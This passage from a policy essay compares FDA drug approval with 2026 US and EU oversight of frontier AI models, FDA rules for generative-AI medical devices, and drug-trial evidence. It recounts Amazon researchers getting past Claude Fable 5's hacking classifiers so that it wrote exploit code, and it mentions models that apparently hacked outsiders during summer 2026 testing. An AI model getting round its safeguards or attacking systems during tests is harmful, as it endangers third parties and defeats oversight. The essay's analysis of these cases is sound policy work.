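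The order's ban on mandatory licensing is narrow. It provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing or "preclearance" requirement, and a later section preserves any authority that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

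According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials had already tried to get round these safeguards before the launch, as had Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's staff. They spent thousands of hours in total, and none found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

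Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

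Anthropic complied but disagreed strongly. It objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It also argued that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's later tests supported its complaint. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but the government does not seem to have published any tests of its own.

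On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic passed those to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's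 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

"Approve" fairly describes what happened after 12 June. Until then, Anthropic could sell the model unless the government objected. After the letter, it could not sell the model until the government agreed, as with a drug under the 1962 law, and it had to satisfy officials who had not published a standard.

Premarket approval might not have prevented the episode, because the testers who examined Fable 5 before its release missed the technique. The closest power in drug law is the emergency suspension of approval, which Congress added in 1962 for imminent hazards. A company whose drug's approval is suspended this way has a right to a prompt hearing, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate.

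### The government's reasons and the legal basis

Officials have explained the decision only in general terms. The administration says Lutnick acted because Amazon had raised concerns about the jailbreak and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

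Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Commerce can send these letters without their agreement. This allows it to act quickly in an emergency, but with few internal checks.

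Its use here was legally doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. The larger problem is that using a chatbot may not count as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user only receives answers to questions and never sees the model's code or weights. The export bureau has treated cloud computing as a service that its rules do not cover.

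The government's best reply concerns "distillation", in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay disputes this argument because the bureau's rules do not treat a merely possible transfer of technology as a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

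Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick a dozen questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Among other things, they asked what technical evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the restriction. A drug company can find the answers to most such questions in the statute or the FDA's regulations.

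### Licensing in disguise

The Cato Institute, the think tank that published Hooper and Henderson's attack on the 1962 drug law, opposes an FDA for AI, but one of its writers has argued that the White House's system is worse. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calls it a "licensing system in disguise". A formal regulator might be slow, and politicians might misuse it, but it would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals, within limits set by Congress. The White House could restrict a model without doing any of this, and nobody outside knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or, later, safe enough to return.

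Kessler's testimony supports the charge that the scheme is voluntary only in name. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI's experience also supports the charge. In late June, at the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and officials reportedly approved access case by case.

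Londoño also concludes that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch and still lost its model. This is arguably worse for developers, since cooperating did not protect the company either.

His comparison perhaps makes drug regulation look better than it is. The FDA can keep a drug off the market for months by asking for more data, as Frances Kelsey did, and the company has little chance of a quick appeal. But Commerce officials didn't have to follow the deadlines and other rules that applied to Kelsey.

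### The August framework and the September accord

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Officials had finished it by 3 August and presented it to companies the next day, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models but not the framework, which the White House still decided to keep private.

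Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The arrangement was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (高, 2026), reports that the framework applies only to closed models, which stay on a company's own servers. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A government would find these hardest to withdraw later, so there is a good case for examining them first. The article also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks a company could not really refuse to take part once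 the White House saw a security risk in its model.

The next agreement was public but even less demanding. In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls. A committee of each company's board would review reports on those controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start.

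Levi and colleagues recall that leading developers made a similar promise in 2023, when they gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments to test their systems before release.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The proposal with the most powerful backers had no published text. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it.

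Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises what was known of the senators' draft bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

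Under these terms, the draft would fall between the 1906 and 1938 drug laws. Developers would have to produce evidence only if someone asked for it, and they could apparently release a model if nobody did. Much would therefore depend on whether officials saw the model in time. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement make developers work with government experts to test models, but the negotiators had not decided who would run the tests. When the talks stalled in late September, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

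Cruz blocked a separate bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before release, compared with up to 30 under the June order. Officials could have used that access to learn more about a model, but it would not by itself have let them refuse it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2025 bill would make developers submit to testing, were also pressing Senate leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.

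The main published proposal in the House, the Great American AI Act, relied on audits. The 269-page bill, released on 4 June, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Members of both parties also introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which was before the House by early August.

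Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took no part in Thune's negotiations and published her own six-point framework on 7 October. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards that models would have to meet. Government and private testers would examine the models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would report safety incidents. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the framework contains no legislative text and that her staff had not decided how to enforce it. It is therefore unclear whether a model that failed its tests would be kept off the market. Cantwell's ideas matter more since the Democrats won the Senate in November, because she may well become the committee's chair.

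In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases if the process was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The company also wrote its own bill, a confidential draft that Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill in Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording of that provision.

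The Senate draft and Anthropic's would both involve the courts. Under the Senate draft, the government could block a model and the developer would have to sue, so months of litigation would hurt the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court first and the model would presumably stay available until the government won, so a long case would favour the developer.

Anthropic's rule would very probably have prevented the action against Fable 5, because officials would have struggled to present a few minor software flaws as an imminent catastrophe. It would also bring back the main weakness of the 1906 drug law by putting the burden of proof on the government. Kelsey could not have met that standard for thalidomide in 1960 or 1961.

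None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to start again.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is already binding law, but it does not require companies to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computing power that would trigger the 2025 Senate bill. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's threshold. It must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

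On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company for documents about its model. If those are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can ask for access to the model, including its source code, to evaluate it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses.

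The developer therefore has to do safety work and document it, as a drug maker does, but it can start selling the model before anyone judges the results. The Commission has to find a reason to intervene. In that respect the Act is closer to the Commerce Department's letter than to drug approval, although the Commission works under published rules and a company can challenge its decisions in EU courts.

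The Commission may make its first serious use of these powers over the break-ins of summer 2026. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the break-ins happened. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model that hacked outsiders only if the hacking happened after the model's release.

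## Intended use in drug law and in general-purpose AI

Drug approval depends on the maker naming an intended use. A company that wants to sell a pill for high blood pressure must show that the pill is safe and effective for that condition, but does not have to show anything about migraine. The developer of a general-purpose model usually names no intended use, which is a serious objection to an FDA for AI.

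### How the FDA works out the intended use

The Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 201.128) defines a drug's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Officials look for evidence of what the company is selling the product for and do not simply take its word. The evidence can include labels, advertisements, remarks by the company's representatives, the product's design or composition, and how the company distributes it. The rule for medical devices, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), has almost the same wording.

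The FDA last revised both rules in 2021. Its notice, *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (Federal Register, 2021), records one commenter's argument that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intended use. The FDA disagreed, quoting four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". A company therefore cannot avoid the rules just by not mentioning a use for which it is plainly selling its product.

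In the revision, the FDA also deleted a sentence that had required a drug maker to supply adequate labelling for an unapproved use it knew about. Under the present wording, a firm does not intend a new use merely because it knows that health care providers are prescribing its approved drug that way.

A drug's label lists its approved use as the "indication". Bodie's report for Congress, *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2021), explains that the FDA approves a drug for a specific disease or condition, in a specific population, with specific packaging and a specific way of giving it.

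### Thalidomide as an approved drug

In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, the drug that Frances Kelsey had kept off the American market. The drug's 2019 label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, lists two uses. One is newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, for which patients take thalidomide with the steroid dexamethasone. The other is erythema nodosum leprosum, a complication of leprosy that affects the skin.

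Myeloma patients take 200 milligrams of thalidomide a day, while leprosy patients take 100 to 300, or up to 400 in severe cases. The leprosy indication excludes using thalidomide alone in patients who already have moderate to severe neuritis, the kind of nerve damage that had worried Kelsey. The warnings now include drowsiness, the effect for which people originally took the drug.

A single capsule of thalidomide can cause severe birth defects, so the FDA allows sales only through a restricted programme. Doctors and pharmacies must be certified by the programme, and patients must sign an agreement. A woman who could become pregnant needs two negative pregnancy tests before she starts, the second within 24 hours of the prescription, and then regular tests throughout treatment. She must also use two reliable methods of contraception or abstain from sex with men. A 2026 FDA letter about a related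 drug refers to the programme as still in force.

Thalidomide is dangerous even for the patients it is meant for. In one trial, 22.5% of myeloma patients who took it with dexamethasone developed clots in their veins, compared with 4.9% of those who took dexamethasone alone. The FDA accepted that risk in a cancer treatment, but it would be unacceptable in a sleeping pill, which is how Merrell wanted to sell the same molecule in 1960. The FDA's judgement that a drug is safe therefore holds only for a particular use, dose and group of patients, with particular precautions.

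### Off-label use

Doctors often prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA has not approved. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed about 1.6 million American outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 and classed 25% as off-label.

That figure comes from a generous test, which counted a prescription as approved if any of the patient's recorded conditions matched the label. Gabapentin, for example, is approved for epilepsy, and some doctors prescribe it for menopausal hot flushes. If a woman with epilepsy took it for hot flushes, the prescription would count as approved. When Blankart and Lichtenberg looked only at the condition linked to each prescription, the off-label share rose to about 44%. However, this stricter test relies on households to report which condition each medicine was for. Bodie cites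 earlier estimates of 12% to 38%.

Some off-label prescribing is good medicine. Doctors give children drugs that companies have tested only in adults, and many standard cancer treatments are off-label. Other off-label uses have little evidence behind them. In a 2006 study that Bodie cites, only 27% of off-label prescriptions had strong scientific support.

Off-label prescribing is legal because Congress gave the FDA power over drugs and their makers, while the states regulate doctors. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA accepts that health care providers may generally prescribe it for unapproved uses they judge medically appropriate. The doctor knows the patient's history, can stop the treatment if it goes badly, and may lose their licence for reckless prescribing. A ban would also hurt patients whose disease is not on any drug's label because no company wanted to pay for the trials.

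Companies have much less freedom. In 2018 AstraZeneca settled a Texas lawsuit alleging that it had promoted Seroquel, an antipsychotic approved for adults, for use in children. Companies have reached other such settlements since 2000.

Drug approval thus covers less of medicine than its reputation suggests. By Blankart and Lichtenberg's figures, at least a quarter of outpatient prescriptions are for uses for which the FDA has never assessed the drug, and those patients depend on a doctor's judgement.

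### The objection for AI

The argument against approving general-purpose models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Approval judges a product against a use.
2. A general-purpose model has no bounded set of uses.
3. A regulator therefore has nothing to judge the model against.

Most decisions about whether to approve a drug depend on its intended use, as thalidomide shows, but there are exceptions. Diethylene glycol, the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, would have been unacceptable in a medicine for any disease. Regulators need to know the use when they have to weigh a benefit against the harm. They can refuse a product without knowing its use if the harm is severe enough or if the benefit is available more safely elsewhere.

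The claim about unbounded uses is right in practice, though officials could still identify some intended uses. If an AI statute copied the FDA's definition, they could treat advertisements for coding help or health advice as evidence of what a developer intends. The list would be long, and users would soon find uses that were not on it.

But approved drugs also have unlisted uses. The FDA judges the uses that a company proposes and leaves the rest to doctors. An AI regulator could likewise test a model for a few declared purposes and tolerate all the others.

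Most people who use a chatbot do so without a professional checking its answers. Someone who asks it about chest pain may be the only person who sees the answer. The FDA's exception for known off-label uses applies to prescribing and use by health care providers, so it would not help a developer that knew people were using its chatbot as a doctor. Drug law can leave the list of uses open because a qualified person is supposed to check each one, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent check.

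Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow if a regulator could judge a model against something other than a use, and there are at least three alternatives.

### Judging hazards instead of uses

A regulator could list the things a model must not do, or must not be able to do, and test for those without needing to know what each customer will use the model for. *Certified Safe* takes roughly this approach, and so does the White House order of June 2026, with its benchmark of hacking ability.

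Limiting an ability itself, whatever its use, works best for a harm so serious that almost no benefit could justify it, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. It works less well for abilities that are also useful. A model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them, so limiting the ability would take the tool away from both. For abilities like these, regulators still have to consider who is using the model and why. In June, the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Claude Mythos 5 again, which allowed a dangerous capability for certain users, much as the FDA allows thalidomide for certain patients.

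A list of hazards also does not let a regulator take a model's benefits into account. Kelsey's successors at the FDA could accept a drug that causes clots and birth defects because they knew it was for cancer. An official with only a list of forbidden behaviours would have to set a fixed limit on each one for every model.

### Approving each product built on a model

Alternatively, regulators could approve the products that companies build with a model rather than the model itself. A tool that drafts discharge notes for hospitals has a definite use, and so does one that screens job applicants. IBM's Christina Montgomery favoured a similar approach in her 2023 Senate testimony.

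This answers the objection for any product with a stated purpose. It does little about a general chatbot that people use for medical or legal advice even though it isn't sold as a medical or legal product. It also doesn't cover harms that don't come from a finished product, such as the break-ins during testing in summer 2026. And if hundreds of products depend on one model, a fault in that model could affect all of them, and no regulator would have examined the model.

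### Limiting the permitted uses

A developer could also limit its model to certain uses by forbidding all others. It might do this in its terms of service, as a condition of approval (the deployment card in *Certified Safe* would restrict where and how a company may offer its model), or with technical safeguards that block certain requests.

Terms of service are a weak limit on use by themselves, because a user can ignore them and the developer may never find out. A developer could also abuse them by banning medical questions while letting its chatbot answer them. Under a definition of intended use like the FDA's, regulators could look beyond the terms to the product's design and marketing.

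Safeguards are closer to the controls on thalidomide, which stop a pharmacy from dispensing the capsules unless someone has done the checks. But a pharmacist deals with one identifiable patient at a time, whereas Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users of Fable 5 were foreign. Amazon's researchers also soon bypassed the model's safeguards. Users of an open-weight model may be able to remove its safeguards. Limits on use are therefore most believable for models that stay on the developer's servers, and regulators would have to test the limits as well as read them.

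### How the FDA clears AI devices now

The FDA already faces this problem because companies are putting AI into medical devices. It follows the second approach and judges each product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a June briefing for Congress, counts about 1,450 devices authorised since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

Software counts as a device only if it has a medical purpose. Congress has excluded programs for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records. It has also excluded some tools that advise doctors, if doctors can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA could therefore have authority over a language model in one product but not over the same model in another.

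Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires them to be equivalent to an older device. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through "de novo" review instead. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

The law also lets the FDA exempt a type of moderate-risk device from 510(k) notification. According to the Congressional Research Service, such an exemption "had been under consideration" for several types of AI radiology device. It would have let makers sell these devices without first showing the FDA that they matched older products, though makers would still have had to follow the general rules on manufacturing quality and reporting harm.

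Under all these routes, the FDA reviews a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay much the same, but AI developers expect to keep improving their software. To allow for this, the FDA lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan describing future modifications and how it will assess them. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

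Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. Its plan would describe the retraining, the accuracy each new version must reach and how the company will inform users. The company could release a version that meets those terms immediately. Flagging tumours as well would add an intended use, so the company would generally have to go back to the FDA.

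The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The agency had accepted some plans before then, as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans suit a company that controls its own software, but they are harder to use for a device built on another company's model, because the device maker may not know what the next update will change or when it will arrive.

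In June the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device using generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other new content. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get devices cleared, describes a possible exception called UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to hold the conversation, but its maker limited the model's role by using a fixed protocol to determine the underlying steps. Whether UpDoc counts as a generative AI device may depend on how much of a device has to be generative.

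### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper, and asked the public 26 questions about it. The agency stresses on the paper's web page that it is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

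The FDA recognises the difficulty with open-ended products. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency contrasts software that has bounded inputs and predictable outputs with tools that accept almost any input and may give different answers to similar questions.

**Risk.** The FDA suggests rating each function on two scales. One measures how far the software acts by itself:

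1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts autonomously.

The other scale rates the harm that could result from relying on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

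The FDA would judge an answer by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The agency would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, because a chat that starts with general information can drift into telling a patient what to do. It would count telling everybody to go to hospital as a failure too.

These scales refine intended use, since a maker would have to state how independently its device acts and how harmful a mistake could be. But Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. The FDA also does not settle which generative AI products are devices, which is the question that matters most for a general-purpose chatbot.

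**Competency tests.** The FDA bases its approach to testing on how physicians train and qualify. Examiners test medical students on a sample of knowledge and skills, not on every patient they might meet, and supervisors then watch them work. The FDA would start with laboratory tests, or benchmarks, and then move on to what it calls clinical confirmation.

The benchmarks would cover ten areas, chosen to suit the device. They include recognising an emergency, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses by weight and understanding patients with different accents. One area tests whether a device stays within its permitted scope when a user tries to trick or emotionally manipulate it. Another tests whether agents detect tool failures and allow a human check before doing anything irreversible.

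For clinical confirmation, the FDA lists five methods in order of rigour:

- running the device on records of real patients;
- letting it work silently alongside normal care, with its answers hidden from those treating the patient;
- testing it on actors who play patients;
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases;
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the device's performance could be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with that of a typical clinician in practice.

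This part of the paper is probably the most useful for the wider argument about AI. It accepts that nobody can test every input and proposes competent medical care as the standard for the device. That standard is available because the device has a medical purpose. A general-purpose model has no equivalent profession whose ordinary practice could set the standard.

The comparison with doctors has limits too. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Adrienne Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, considers the two stages essentially a new name for verification and validation, which device makers already carry out. She also notes that the FDA does not discuss how a maker should set the design requirements that determine a passing score, and she thinks this question should come first.

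**Monitoring after sale.** The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model, while monitoring continues as the model changes. The trade would also save money for device makers, who are the firm's customers. Lenz recalls that the FDA's device centre has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

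If the FDA agreed, some problems would be discovered in the first patients rather than in the maker's tests. That may be acceptable for advice about a rash, but for autonomous treatment of strokes it would weaken the main protection approval provides.

Many devices will rely on a foundation model from another company, and the FDA would still evaluate the finished device. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily send it a confidential file covering such things as the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and how the developer will announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing the confidential information in it.

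The file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA would learn about a general-purpose model without having to approve it, which avoids the objection about unbounded uses. But developers have little reason to take part. The FDA acknowledges a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file worthwhile.

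### The responses

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the deadline of 19 October or soon after, according to *GenAI* (RAPS), a report from a society of regulatory specialists. The comments contained conflicting advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales as a guide to risk but calls for clear criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would give the same device the same rating. The business group opposes treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it directly. It also warns that companies will design products to avoid a higher rating if a small change in rating brings a much heavier burden.

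The Chamber mainly objects to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test specific tasks under a defined intended use, because a general certificate of competence could lead people to assume that a device has abilities nobody has tested. The warning is fair, since a person who passes a medical exam has usually picked up a good deal of common sense that the exam did not cover, and it is much less certain that a model has. Testing by task is also closer to how the FDA judges drugs. However, a device with a very wide purpose would need a very long list of tasks.

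Groups representing health care providers were more concerned about who is responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA had already called for oversight proportionate to risk.

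Doctors can responsibly prescribe a drug off-label, for an unapproved purpose, because they understand the choice and accept the blame if it is a bad one. The providers' request makes this arrangement harder to sustain, because doctors who cannot tell why a device gave its answer are poorly placed to understand the choice or accept the blame for it.

Some legal experts doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates products and the states license the people who practise medicine, so a device that prescribes without a doctor would not clearly belong under either system. The Congressional Research Service notes a suggestion to regulate such devices more like health care providers, possibly with other agencies sharing the work.

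## Clinical trial endpoints and AI safety tests

A regulator needs evidence of how a product behaves, whether it judges the product against a particular use or a list of hazards. For drugs, the most important evidence comes from clinical trials. AI safety tests can look much the same, with thousands of runs and a count of failures, but a clean result usually supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about a drug.

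### How a drug trial produces evidence

Companies normally test a drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, investigators give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and what dose people can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients with the disease to look for early signs that it works and for common side effects. Phase 3 may involve several thousand patients and supplies most of the evidence for approval.

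A patient who improves on a drug might have improved anyway. Many illnesses pass without treatment, some patients feel better because they expect to, and a hopeful doctor may see progress that is not there. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), the rule at 21 CFR 314.126, the purpose of a trial is to separate the drug's effect from influences like these. Congress has required "adequate and well-controlled" investigations since 1962, and this rule defines them. The main features, according to the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, are:

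- A control group. Some patients get the drug, while others get a placebo, a different dose, an existing treatment or nothing. Investigators sometimes use past patients as the comparison, but other differences between the two groups may then explain the result.
- Random assignment. Chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should differ only by luck, even in ways that nobody has measured.
- Blinding. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes cannot colour what they report.
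- A well-defined endpoint and a plan for analysing it, both fixed before the results come in.

Fixing the endpoint in advance stops a company from picking whichever outcome turned out best. The FDA commonly accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. If a company measured 20 unrelated outcomes and chose its endpoint afterwards, a useless drug would have about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

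The FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, which measures how patients feel, function or survive. A company can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour size, which is quicker to measure and is supposed to predict a clinical benefit. The company then has to justify the link between the two. Most AI benchmarks are also surrogates. A model's score on hacking exercises matters because it may predict what the model could do to a real network, but there is often little evidence for that link.

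### How many trials the FDA requires

The FDA long expected two "pivotal" trials, the trials on which an approval mainly rests. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that the agency would normally require one, along with other confirming evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The change was smaller than it sounded, because Congress had allowed approval on that basis since 1997, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had a single pivotal trial. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA officials were nonetheless concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

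The FDA's June draft guidance is more cautious than the announcement. A company relying on one trial will generally need either a highly persuasive result or strong confirming evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. FDA reviewers may still recommend a second trial.

A hypothetical example shows what a second trial adds. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects 90% of the drugs that work. After one trial per drug, 90 of the drugs that work would pass, along with about 22 of the 900 that don't, so a fifth of the apparent successes would be useless. If every successful drug then had to pass a second, independent trial, 81 good drugs would get through, and probably at most one useless drug. When confirming evidence takes the place of the second trial, it has to screen out those useless drugs instead.

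The guidance also warns that two identical trials can share an undetected flaw, so two trials with different designs may be more persuasive. Likewise, an AI developer that runs the same benchmark twice can miss a flaw in the benchmark both times.

### The rule of three

A trial has one main endpoint for effectiveness, but harm can take any form, so investigators record whatever goes wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no cases of a particular harm does not show that a treatment is harmless.

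The rule of three puts a limit on the remaining risk. If *n* independent trials show no harm, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here a "trial" means one patient or one test run. If each patient has a probability *p* of suffering the harm, the chance that all *n* escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

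Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

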